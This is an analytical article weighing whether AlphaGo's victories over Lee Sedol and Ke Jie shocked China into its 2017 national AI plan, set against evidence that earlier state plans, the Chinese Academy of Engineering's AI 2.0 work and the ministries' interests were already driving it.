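# AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment" in artificial intelligence

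## The two AlphaGo matches and how China saw them

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built it. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. Less than two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030.

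Observers disagree about whether the matches led to China's 2017 AI plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, argues in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo's victories became the country's "Sputnik moment" in AI. Several China specialists dispute this, including Jeffrey Ding. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream*, an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he rejects the common belief that China's AI planning began with the 2017 document.

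A Sputnik moment is a rival's visible technical success that shocks a country into a national effort to catch up. The phrase refers to October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. Americans followed it across the night sky, tuned in to its radio signal and worried that the Soviets had overtaken them. They usually credit the shock with the founding of NASA, large federal subsidies for mathematics and science teaching, and the space race that put Neil Armstrong on the Moon in 1969.

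Others had applied the phrase to AlphaGo before Kai-Fu Lee did. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* used it in July 2017, crediting the New York Times. In August, James Vincent's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017), published on the technology news site The Verge, called AlphaGo the second Sputnik. Lee concedes that the excitement in China fell somewhat short of the American reaction to Sputnik in 1957.

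### The matches and the plan

Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo 4–1 in a match played in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, winning only the fourth game. Google DeepMind's own match report, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called the result a milestone that came a decade earlier than many had predicted.

Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. He lost all three games, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and the other two by resignation. Few people can have expected him to win. Around the turn of the year, the same version of the program had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, including three against Ke Jie. After the first Wuzhen game, he said that AlphaGo had still played quite like a human the year before, but he now compared it to a god of Go, in comments that the American Go E-Journal (2017) took from the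 New York Times.

On 20 July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), dated 8 July. It set goals for 2020 and 2025, and aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

### Why Go mattered, and why it was hard

Go comes from China, where it is called *weiqi*. *Where does AlphaGo go* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) dates the earliest written record of the game to the Western Zhou dynasty (1046–771 BC), and it reached Korea and Japan more than a thousand years later. In imperial China it was one of the four arts a scholar had to master, along with music, calligraphy and painting. Kai-Fu Lee writes that people believed it gave players refinement and wisdom. A machine's win at Go, even against a Korean player, therefore had a meaning in China that a win at chess did not.

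In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and the other's stones. Computers had been weak at the game for two reasons. The first is the number of possible games, which Wang and colleagues put on the order of 10<sup>700</sup>, far too many for any machine to work through. The second is that positions are hard to judge. A chess program can count the pieces to get a rough idea of who is ahead, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it, and strong players judge by feel how solid a group is or how much more territory it may yield. Before 2015 the best programs had reached the level of a good amateur and could beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

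DeepMind dealt with both difficulties using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Its engineers trained a "policy network" on about 30 million moves from games between strong human players, until it could predict which moves an expert would consider. They then had the program play huge numbers of games against versions of itself and strengthened the choices that led to wins, a method called reinforcement learning. They used the self-play games to train a "value network", which estimates the chance of winning from any position. During a match, these networks guide a tree search through possible continuations. The policy network picks a few promising moves, the search follows each through likely replies, and the value network, together with quick simulated games, scores the resulting positions. Those scores count for or against the move that led there. AlphaGo plays the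 move the search has explored most often.

Ke Jie's half-point loss is poor evidence that he came close to winning, because AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning regardless of the margin. It will choose a nearly certain win by a point and a half over a riskier one by twenty.

### Reactions in China

Chinese Go professionals had expected a machine to win some day, but not so soon. On the day of the first Seoul game, Jiang Zhujiu, who holds the top rank of nine dan, told the news site Phoenix that he had been prepared to call the match a victory for the computer if it won even once. He had guessed that this might happen in the fifth game, after the program had had time to learn. The immediate win surprised him, and so did some of Lee Sedol's mistakes. The scientists in the same report (Zhu, 2016) were calmer. Their view, that it is quite normal for machines to surpass people, was used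 as the headline.

Many researchers took this longer view, and they usually compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An article in a Chinese science magazine, *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016; roughly, "Human–machine match stirs up the AI debate again"), placed AlphaGo at the end of a series that began with Deep Blue. The series included a 2006 match in which a computer from the Chinese company Inspur beat five grandmasters of Chinese chess, 11 to 9. Still, the article described Go as a last fortress of human intelligence and reported that the result had brought worry along with admiration.

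Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, was not surprised either. In *Artificial Intelligence Witnesses a Bright Prospect*, a Fudan University interview from after the first two Seoul games, he pointed out that Deep Blue's win had also drawn worldwide attention and now looked like one more step in the history of technology. But he also said that China lagged behind the United States in AI, and he attributed the American lead to strong universities and companies willing to spend heavily on research. Although the match had not impressed him, he still wanted the Chinese government to make AI a top priority, together with Internet Plus, its policy of spreading internet technology through the economy.

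Wang and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called the match a milestone but said AlphaGo contained no new concepts or methods. In their view, DeepMind had combined known techniques on a massive scale, and the importance of the victory was "more of psychological nature". They also conjectured that a program built like AlphaGo could handle any decision problem that a human with limited resources can.

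On 31 March 2016, sixteen days after the last Seoul game, *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, described a Chinese team that planned to challenge the program.

By the time of the Wuzhen games, the people closest to the subject had grown calmer. Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to about 50 preschool children in the town, had felt a sense of crisis in 2016 and feared for the future of the game. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reports that a year later he was indifferent to the results and was thinking about how AI could help his teaching. Minlie Huang of Tsinghua University in Beijing expected the event to set off a new round of discussion about AI in China, and he hoped the country would put more into basic research and chase fewer fashionable applications. His colleague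 Jie Tang said that as many as 120 students came to a machine-learning course with 60 places. That interest had presumably built up before Ke Jie's match.

### How many people watched in 2016

Kai-Fu Lee writes that the five Seoul games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, but he names no source in that passage and does not explain who counted them or how. The researcher Gabriele de Seta repeats the figure in an essay on Chinese AI and quotes Kai-Fu Lee's book immediately afterward, so the essay is probably not an independent source.

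Google's figures are much lower. Just after the last game, the company reported that "tens of millions" had watched live streams of the match in China and that a hashtag for it had drawn 200 million pageviews on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. One fan can account for dozens of pageviews. Mcdonald (2017), *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, an Associated Press report, gives Google's count from a year later, which was 60 million online viewers in China. Google had good reason to advertise a large audience, but its count is still less than a quarter of Kai-Fu Lee's.

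The two figures may measure different things. Google counted only people who watched online, so television viewers could account for part of the gap. The 280 million may also be a total for the five games, with a person who watched every game counted five times. That would average 56 million a game, close to Google's 60 million, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. If the figure meant 280 million different people, it would equal nearly two-fifths of China's internet users at the end of 2016, who numbered some 730 million by the government's count. Google's 60 million is the safer figure to use.

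It is still a very large audience. The YouTube broadcast of the first game peaked at 99,896 viewers, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. A peak is smaller than a total, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but the difference in scale is clear.

### The blocked broadcast of 2017

Most people in China could not watch Ke Jie's match live. Chinese media had given it plenty of attention in the days before, and the state broadcaster, China Central Television, had planned to show it. Shortly before the first game, the authorities banned live coverage, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017). Google streamed the match in Mandarin and English on YouTube, which China blocks.

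China Digital Times, a website that collects leaked censorship orders, published the wording of the ban from a notice to the media, and International Business Times quoted it at length. Websites could not carry a live stream, and any outlet that had announced one had to withdraw it at once. The notice also banned live text commentary, photographs and posts from personal media accounts, as well as alerts from websites and apps about "the course or result of the match". Chinese officials do not confirm such orders, but what happened on the day was consistent with the notice. Three Chinese journalists also told the news site Quartz that local authorities had verbally instructed them not to stream the event.

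Mcdonald found that Chinese newspapers and websites still covered Ke Jie's first defeat, but only briefly and without mentioning Google. Sixth Tone (2017), an English-language outlet in Shanghai, named the company in a story the same day, which suggests that the rule was looser for foreign readers. Two days later, a Reuters report in Fortune (2017) described the match as widely covered by local news outlets and on social media, where Ke Jie was posting about it to some 3.5 million followers. A Go fan in Beijing could therefore learn the result easily, but could not easily watch the match live without using a virtual private network to get round the filters.

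It is unclear why the censors stepped in. Axios assumed that Beijing wanted to hide its champion's humiliation, and the ban on alerts about the result fits that explanation. Google's bad relations with the government seem the more likely reason. The company had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking, and its logo was visible on the live streams. Chinese outlets could report that Ke Jie had lost, but they left out Google's name. The censorship is odd either way, because the Chinese Go Association and the Zhejiang provincial sports bureau co-hosted the event with Google.

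The ban also casts doubt on a scene that has become part of the Sputnik story. In a 2019 article, Newsweek described Kai-Fu Lee sitting in his Beijing office during the Ke Jie match, "glued to the television" like millions of others, with most of China watching. Mcdonald reported after the first game that there had been no television coverage. Zhejiang's provincial channel did carry a programme of commentary on the match, so the blackout was not complete, but that falls far short of most of China watching the games live. Lee may well have seen them some other way, but in his own account he describes looking out of his office window during the match and does not mention a television.

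Newsweek seems to have attributed the mass live audience of the 2016 Seoul match to the 2017 match in China. The mistake is easy to make because a Chinese teenager's defeat in China fits the Sputnik comparison better than a Korean's defeat in Seoul. But the Seoul match, played sixteen months before the 2017 Plan came out, is the one Kai-Fu Lee himself credits with starting China's "artificial intelligence fever".

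## The case that AlphaGo set off China's AI drive

### Two professors in the New York Times

The first prominent report that AlphaGo had influenced China's government appeared in the week of the 2017 Plan. *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), by Paul Mozur of the New York Times, cites two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. Both told Mozur that Lee Sedol's defeat had profoundly affected Chinese politicians. They called the event a sort of Sputnik moment and said it had opened the way for new money to flow into the field. Mozur himself ranked AlphaGo among the greatest spurs to the plan.

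This testimony about politicians comes from people who had dealt with the government. The professors also told Mozur that Beijing was preparing to invest billions of dollars in ambitious projects, start-ups and academic research, so they seem to have known something about officials' plans. They spoke more than a year before Kai-Fu Lee's book came out, so they cannot have taken the idea from it. Lee may have taken the phrase from the Times.

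It is less clear which match the professors meant by "the event". Their remark about money comes straight after Mozur's account of Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017. But that match ended only six weeks before the date on the 2017 Plan, leaving very little time to draft a national strategy and find funds for it. The Seoul match ended nearly sixteen months before that date, and it is also the one the professors clearly linked to politicians. Quartz grouped the matches together almost at once, reporting that according to the professors "these Go defeats" had played a role in the government's ambitions.

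### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Kai-Fu Lee writes that some Americans saw AlphaGo's victories as another triumph for Western technology companies, but that people in Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where his fund is headquartered, took them as a challenge and an inspiration.

As the excitement spread, investors poured money into AI start-ups. Founders moved their companies into AI or simply relabelled them as AI companies, and students enrolled in advanced degrees and watched foreign researchers' lectures on their phones. Less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game, the central government issued a plan promising more funding, policy support and national coordination. Investors responded to the plan, according to Kai-Fu Lee, and Chinese venture capital made up 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, passing the American share for the first time.

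This account is appealing because each group encourages the next. Kai-Fu Lee thinks that when Chinese investors, entrepreneurs and officials all concentrate on one industry, they can shake the world. On this account, AlphaGo only had to start a boom that officials would want to join, and didn't have to be the government's only reason to act.

But he does not support every step equally well. He says outright that the Seoul match spurred on "the Chinese technology community", and he was there to see it. He offers only a date for the government's part, placing the plan right after Ke Jie's defeat and leaving the reader to infer that the defeat led to the plan. The investment figure also has a timing problem, because it covers a year that was more than half over when the plan appeared.

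Two publishers who reprinted the passage drew different conclusions from it. The Asia Society's introduction says the Ke Jie match set off Beijing's rush to catch up with the United States. The Canadian broadcaster TVO, introducing much the same pages, says the match ignited China's AI start-up industry. TVO's version is closer to what Kai-Fu Lee wrote, although he dates the AI fever to the Seoul match a year earlier.

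### His interests and his larger thesis

Kai-Fu Lee has unusually good credentials for this subject. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he wrote a program that in 1986 beat a member of the world championship team at Othello, a simpler board game than Go. He later developed AI products at Apple, Microsoft and Google, and he now runs Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. At a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations talk, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said the firm invested "basically" only in China and that AI was its biggest area.

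So he saw investors' excitement first-hand, but he also stands to gain if people believe in it, and he was open about this in the talk. He said the companies he funds had sold "a lot more" after the 2017 Plan because banks that read it became more willing to buy AI software. He also said he knew of no State Council money attached to the plan. In his view, Beijing sets the tone and local governments decide what to spend. That is slightly at odds with the professors' talk of new funds, though they may have had other programmes in mind.

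The Sputnik story also supports the book's larger thesis, which he summarised for the same audience. He argued that AI has had one real breakthrough in six decades, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Most of the remaining work is applying it, which depends more on competent engineers, ruthless entrepreneurs and data than on brilliant scientists. The United States had about ten times as many of the very best experts. But by his rough estimate, China had three to four times as many users, each producing three to four times as much data, which gave Chinese companies about a tenfold advantage in data.

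AlphaGo fits this scheme well. A Western laboratory showed what deep learning could do, and China, which was well suited to applying it, took notice. That fit gives Kai-Fu Lee a reason to prefer a single dramatic beginning, though the story may still be true.

The thesis has doubters in China. Gregory C. Allen, of the Washington think tank CNAS, made four trips there in the second half of 2018. He reports in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that many of the people he met thought a shortage of top researchers would hold the country back. He cites a Tsinghua University study that counted 977 top AI specialists in China and 5,518 in the United States.

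### What the Chinese military saw in AlphaGo

The strongest written evidence for AlphaGo's influence comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A summary in the journal *China Military Science*, dated 2 April 2016, eighteen days after the last game in Seoul, describes a workshop on the match and what it meant for the use of AI in military command.

In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, wrote that the PLA has usually drawn its lessons from other countries' wars, but that its thinking about AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game". Lee Sedol's defeat, she wrote, appeared to have caught the imagination of the PLA's leaders and led to high-level seminars. Her article came out on 5 June 2017, before the 2017 Plan, so she was not interpreting the match in light of the plan.

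In a longer report that November, *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania explains that AlphaGo interested the strategists because winning at Go takes complex analysis and planning. They thought a machine that could do this might also help direct a war. One Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Some writers expected a "singularity" in warfare, a point at which fighting moves too fast for humans to follow. Commanders would then supervise the machines without taking part in each decision.

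Senior military bodies also took up the idea. According to Allen, a command body under the Central Military Commission, which controls the PLA, wrote several months after the Seoul match that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command. Kania quotes very similar words from the commission's Joint Staff Department, so both are probably citing the same document. The 2017 Plan lists support for command decisions among the military uses of AI. The match may have influenced that, although the drafters could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

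PLA strategists could have taken the idea of using AI to help command from American defence research. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy to regain a military edge through AI, robotics and related technologies. In several articles they also analysed Deep Green, an American project of the mid-2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop and generate options for the commander. Strategists later saw almost exactly this use in AlphaGo. On 28 January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the PLA's own newspaper had already announced the dawn of an "intelligentised", or AI-based, military revolution. AlphaGo seems to have given a vivid example to people who already held the idea.

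Kania is careful about how much the writings prove. In 2017 the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, and she thought its technical and command officers probably disagreed. The PLA may also have had motives unrelated to Go. Kania suggests that AI could appeal to commanders who distrust their subordinates and prefer to keep decisions at the top, and a later essay in War on the Rocks links the PLA's turn to AI with President Xi Jinping's distrust of his own commanders.

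### How the claim grew

The best argument for the AlphaGo account is that government advisers, an investor and military writers all point to the Seoul match, but they support different claims. Kai-Fu Lee shows at most that the match excited China's technology industry. The professors go further, saying it affected politicians and helped bring in money. Neither they nor Kania say the match alone caused the 2017 Plan.

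Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, come close to crediting AlphaGo with setting off China's AI drive in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). In their account, the drive began with Xi's personal reaction to the defeat of the world's Go champion. Xi declared that China had to lead in AI and set the targets for 2020 and 2025 himself.

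Allison and Schmidt present this as a summary of Kai-Fu Lee's book. Yet in the passages that the Asia Society and TVO reprinted, which cover both the matches and the plan, Kai-Fu Lee never mentions Xi. He credits the plan to "the Chinese central government" and describes no one's personal reaction. Allison and Schmidt's footnote for the targets cites Jeffrey Ding's testimony to a US congressional commission, and the words they take from it describe the goals but not who set them. Kai-Fu Lee had guided Allison on a tour of Zhongguancun, so Allison may have heard the story in conversation, but he and Schmidt don't say so in the essay.

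The two men also confuse two of AlphaGo's matches. They correctly date Lee Sedol's defeat to 2016, but later write that AlphaGo beat "the Go world's top champion Lee Sedol" in 2017, when its opponent was Ke Jie. Without a better source, the story of Xi's reaction should not count as evidence.

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, gives an account of the plan that matches Kai-Fu Lee's almost word for word, but he adds that Xi has set aside $150 billion in government funding for AI. He seems to have confused government funding with the 2017 Plan's target for China's AI industry, which was to be worth about $150 billion by 2030.

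### The story as an argument for an American response

Allison and Schmidt told the story to call for a national effort in the United States. At the time, Schmidt chaired a commission that Congress had set up to work out an American AI strategy. Allen had made a similar appeal in late 2017 in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, published on the Council on Foreign Relations website. He gives the most careful defence of the comparison with Sputnik.

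Allen argues that Sputnik frightened Americans into action because it showed them that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. AlphaGo, he argues, showed China the same about AI. He wanted the United States to respond with a comparable surge of attention and money, and he complained that the Trump administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's AI budget by 10%. He warned that if Americans waited for their own Sputnik moment, it would probably come too late.

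Allen is more convincing that China learned the importance of AI from AlphaGo than that China learned it was behind. Chinese researchers such as Zhang Wenqiang hardly needed AlphaGo to know about the gap. But AlphaGo could still have made politicians who had paid little attention to AI care more about it, as the professors Mozur cited described.

Ding objects to the Cold War comparison more generally. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that the superpowers could count missiles, which kept Americans worrying about a "missile gap", but that nobody can count AI that way. He compares AI to electricity, which changed many industries over a long period, and thinks that how widely each country uses it will matter most. He also worries that talk of a technological cold war could become self-fulfilling, and notes that interest groups have a reason to claim their country is falling behind,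 because the claim helps them ask for money.

That last point applies in both countries. After the 2017 Plan, many Western observers thought they had to catch up with China, while Chinese strategists had been writing that China was behind. Ding's objection does not settle whether AlphaGo influenced Beijing, because people can react to a shock as if they were in an arms race even when the comparison is poor. His objection is a stronger argument against using the story to decide what the United States should do next.

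### The phrase changes sides

American writers soon applied the phrase to their own country. VentureBeat's *U.S. officials are having a Sputnik moment over AI innovation in China* appeared in November 2017, less than four months after the 2017 Plan. It used the phrase for China's rapid growth as an economic and technological power, not for a single event like a satellite launch or a lost match. A year later David Ignatius (2018) reported in the Washington Post that business and government leaders agreed China's use of AI "should be" a Sputnik moment for America. By then people were using the phrase to ask for a national effort that had not yet happened.

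Worry about China's AI investment reached US presidential politics in 2019, when Pete Buttigieg warned at the first Democratic primary debate that China was investing enough to "run circles around us" in AI and called for more investment at home. The Intercept (2019) described this as the subject's move from think-tank concern to political talking point.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to perform as well as ChatGPT and other leading American systems, and commentators called it America's Sputnik moment. Not everyone agreed, and one opinion piece was titled *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria argued that the release was in some ways a bigger event than Sputnik, because few people in 1957 had believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced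 than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company. Americans had assumed that their money, chips and talent for innovation would keep them well ahead. DeepSeek resembles Sputnik more closely than AlphaGo does in this respect, because DeepSeek and Sputnik each upset a country that had thought it was in the lead.

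## The case that the 2017 Plan was already under way

Several China specialists think the AlphaGo story leaves out most of what happened inside the Chinese government. In their view, officials, scientists and companies had been working towards a national AI programme for some time, and the 2017 Plan brought their work together.

### What the 2017 Plan contains

The plan covers subjects from machine-learning theory to courtrooms, fish farms and parcel sorting. It opens with the reasons for acting (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The drafters wrote that the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing and brain science had brought AI to a new stage, and that developed countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that the Chinese economy needed a new source of growth, and that AI could help with an ageing population, pollution and what they called social stability. They also admitted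 that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

The drafters set goals for three dates, each with a target for the "core" AI industry and a larger one for related industries.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
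| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding (2018) points out in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that these figures are for gross output, meaning an industry's sales to final users and to other industries. He compares them with a market research firm's estimate that China's AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. On that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to reach the first target. The line between core and related industries is unclear. Ding's best guide is an earlier government plan, which counted chips, deep learning and computer vision as core AI but put smart cars, wearable devices and robots in other categories.

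The plan does not mention AlphaGo, Go or DeepMind. Wang Zhigang, the Communist Party secretary of the Ministry of Science and Technology, did not mention them either when he explained the plan in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua on 21 July 2017. He gave much the same reasons as the plan and traced AI back to the American scientists who named it in 1956.

This silence is weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence. The Chinese government was unlikely to credit an American company's Go match in a state plan, and two months earlier Chinese newspapers had left Google's name out of their reports on Ke Jie's defeat. Still, the science ministry did not avoid the name. On the day of Wang's interview, his fellow vice-minister Li Meng said that China would welcome research centres from companies such as Google and Amazon (Zhang, 2017, *Push for AI to strengthen global links*, China Daily).

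### The plans that came before

Ding traces the government's approach to February 2006, when the State Council issued a science and technology plan for the years to 2020. The plan came with an estimated 500 billion yuan for research and set up sixteen megaprojects, which are technology programmes the state selects for long-term funding. They included chip manufacturing and large nuclear reactors. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) goes back further, to the 863 Plan, a state research programme that began in 1986 and had targets for computing and electronics. The paper is less reliable on recent policy, since it dates Made in China 2025 to 2018 instead of 2015.

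Made in China 2025, released in May 2015, was meant to reduce China's dependence on other countries for high-end manufacturing, and it gave priority to "smart" factories. The State Council launched Internet Plus the same year, with guidelines that called for public AI services delivered over internet platforms. So AI appeared in a State Council document before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, though only as part of a policy about the internet.

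In April 2016 three government bodies issued a robotics plan with a goal of making 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. Another plan that year dealt with AI by name and tied it to Internet Plus. Its goals for 2018 included a market of about 100 billion yuan and an industry in step with the rest of the world. The 2017 Plan set nearly the same goal of keeping pace, but for 2020. It seems to have taken the goal from the earlier plan and extended the deadline.

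In July 2016 the government published a five-year science plan with fifteen new megaprojects that would run to 2030, on subjects such as quantum communication, neuroscience and cybersecurity, but none on AI. Another 2016 plan, for emerging industries, put AI sixth in a list of 69 tasks for the central government. In February 2017 the government added a sixteenth megaproject, called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". Li Keqiang then became the first premier to mention AI in the annual report to the legislature. In June, a month before the 2017 Plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry.

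Ding concludes from this history that the 2017 Plan "formalizes" a focus on AI that was already widely known. He gives much of the credit to companies and local governments, which had their own AI plans and did not wait for the central government. According to figures he cites, China gained more AI companies and more AI investment in 2014–2016 than in all earlier years combined.

Ding still calls AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol "one turning point" in China's view of AI, relying on the two professors who spoke to the New York Times. This is compatible with his view that the planning began before 2017.

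*关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (roughly, "Proposals for developing China's AI technology and industry") appeared in a Chinese science journal in 2016, soon after the match. It opens with AlphaGo's win and the unprecedented public attention to AI, but it bases its argument for government support on Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, commitments the government had made the year before.

### AI 2.0 and the Chinese Academy of Engineering

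The sixteenth megaproject came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government on technology. AI 2.0 was the Academy's name for a new stage of AI and the research programme it proposed. Its chief advocate was Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Academy and Zhejiang University, who set out the idea in late 2016. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) starts with three failures. A British government-commissioned report of 1973 had dismissed much of the field, Japan had spent $850 million on an "intelligent" computer without a breakthrough, and an American project had tried to write down all of human common sense by hand. Pan thought these efforts failed because they did not suit the information available at the time.

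He argued that this had changed, and named four outside forces behind AI 2.0. Phones, sensors and networks had spread everywhere. Demand from cities, hospitals and factories had replaced academic curiosity as the driver of research. Researchers had moved on from imitating human intelligence to combining people and machines. There was also far more data to learn from.

AlphaGo is not one of the four, and Pan does not write as if it had badly shaken him. In his introduction, he writes that it "shocked much of the media" and drew worldwide attention, but he mentions it alongside IBM's medical system Watson, Microsoft's chatbot and the roughly 140 AI start-ups that large technology companies had bought since 2011. Later he uses AlphaGo as an example of turning data into knowledge, then moves straight on to DeepMind software that saved electricity in Google's data centres, because Chinese data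 centres needed something similar. He also thought it unlikely that machines would surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years.

His paper matters because so much of it reappears in the 2017 Plan. Pan recommended research in five areas:

- turning big data into knowledge
- "crowd intelligence", which draws on many people working together over the internet
- "cross-media" systems that combine text, images and sound
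- hybrids of human and machine intelligence
- autonomous machines such as driverless vehicles

The plan lists eight areas of basic theory. The first five are Pan's, in a slightly different order and with "crowd" translated as "swarm". The drafters added advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing.

Even the plan's title resembles Pan's language. He defined AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI", and in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, an editorial from early 2017, he also called it next-generation AI. Wang Zhigang told Xinhua that "new generation" was the scientists' own term. After the plan came out, Pan presented its research goals in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, still using the name AI 2.0.

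Ten months before the date on the 2017 Plan, the Academy already had the Plan's 2030 deadline and the core of its research programme. According to a Fudan University notice, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the Academy held a meeting on 1 September 2016 to found an expert committee for AI 2.0. The science ministry had commissioned the Academy to write a strategy for leading in AI by 2030, and the experts intended to cover big data, group intelligence, cross-media reasoning, hybrid intelligence and unmanned systems. The notice adds that "the governor of China" had approved the idea. China has no such office, so this is probably a clumsy translation of a reference to a national leader, but it is unclear which one.

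It is harder to say when the work began. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (2020) dates the plan "2015–2030", although the plan itself has no 2015 starting date. Wu, Lu and colleagues, who wrote the article, took part in various stages of the planning. They thank the Academy's "AI 2.0 in China" consulting project in their acknowledgements, so they may have been counting from the start of that study, but this is only a guess. Neither their abstract nor Synced's news report on the article, *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI*, explains the date.

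A Chinese reader of the article claimed, in notes posted on a website for programmers, that the drafting started in January 2016, two months before the Seoul match. According to the reader, the science ministry brought together more than 220 specialists from universities, research institutes, companies and government to draft the plan. That would be strong evidence against the AlphaGo account, but the claim is second-hand and fits badly with the other dates. If the ministry had so many people drafting a national AI plan in January, it is odd that the July list of megaprojects left AI out and that the Academy founded its expert committee only in September. The reader may have got the date wrong. The September meeting is the earliest firm date for work on a strategy to 2030.

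### Planners, ministries and companies

Within two weeks of the plan's release, its translators published an analysis of why the government had written it, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). In it, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre calls the plan "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning".

Creemers explains that Chinese planners begin with the "dominant contradiction" of the period, which at the time was the gap between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. From it they derive layers of smaller problems that they must solve before the country can move to its next stage. Since Deng Xiaoping's time, leaders have looked to science and technology for many of the solutions. AI was the latest of these, after a long drive to spread computers and the internet through government and the economy.

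Creemers compares the 2017 Plan to a list of wishes for Santa, whereas the Moon landing had one clear objective. He thinks the drafters included some phrases only to "soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needs consensus, though he still expected the government to put considerable resources into the plan. His description is a good argument against likening the plan to the American space programme that followed Sputnik. It is less useful for deciding what prompted the plan, because a shock can also speed up an ordinary bureaucratic process. The analysis does not mention AlphaGo, although Kania, who wrote one part of it, had only two months earlier credited the match with influencing the Chinese military.

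Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Graham Webster of Yale Law School write that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and "clearly" drove the plan to stay relevant. Their account finds some support in the plan, which connects AI with the government's existing programmes for chips, brain science, quantum computing and robotics, and places the office in charge of implementation inside the ministry. But Triolo and Webster infer the ministry's motive from who stood to gain, and they quote no one involved in the drafting.

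Ding strengthens their case by comparing the plan with its predecessor, the Internet Plus AI plan, which had put the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator in charge of promoting the AI industry. The science ministry is the only one of the four that the 2017 Plan names. There had been similar rivalry over the 2006 science plan. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers had worked on it, and their quarrels became public in 2004, when prominent Chinese scientists criticised the draft in a special issue of the journal Nature for giving bureaucrats too much control over research.

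The other ministries soon became involved. When the science ministry launched the AI megaproject on 15 November, the new office was to work with fifteen ministries and departments, according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from the American technology trade group USITO. A month later the industry ministry published its own three-year AI plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*.

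Companies wanted a national programme too. In March 2015, a year before the Seoul match, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, used his seat on the country's main political advisory body to propose a state-backed AI project called "China Brain". Liu Qingfeng, who heads the speech-recognition company iFlytek, called for a national AI strategy as a member of the national legislature. At the November launch, the science ministry chose Baidu to build a national platform for self-driving cars and iFlytek to build one for speech. These choices do not show that either man shaped the plan, since the ministry would probably have wanted the country's leading AI companies anyway.

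### American policy as a model

Three Obama administration reports on AI, the first published in October 2016, may also have influenced the 2017 Plan. Ding, citing a 2017 article by Allen and Kania, notes that the Chinese plan resembles these reports, which suggests that its drafters knew them well. He does not say which passages match.

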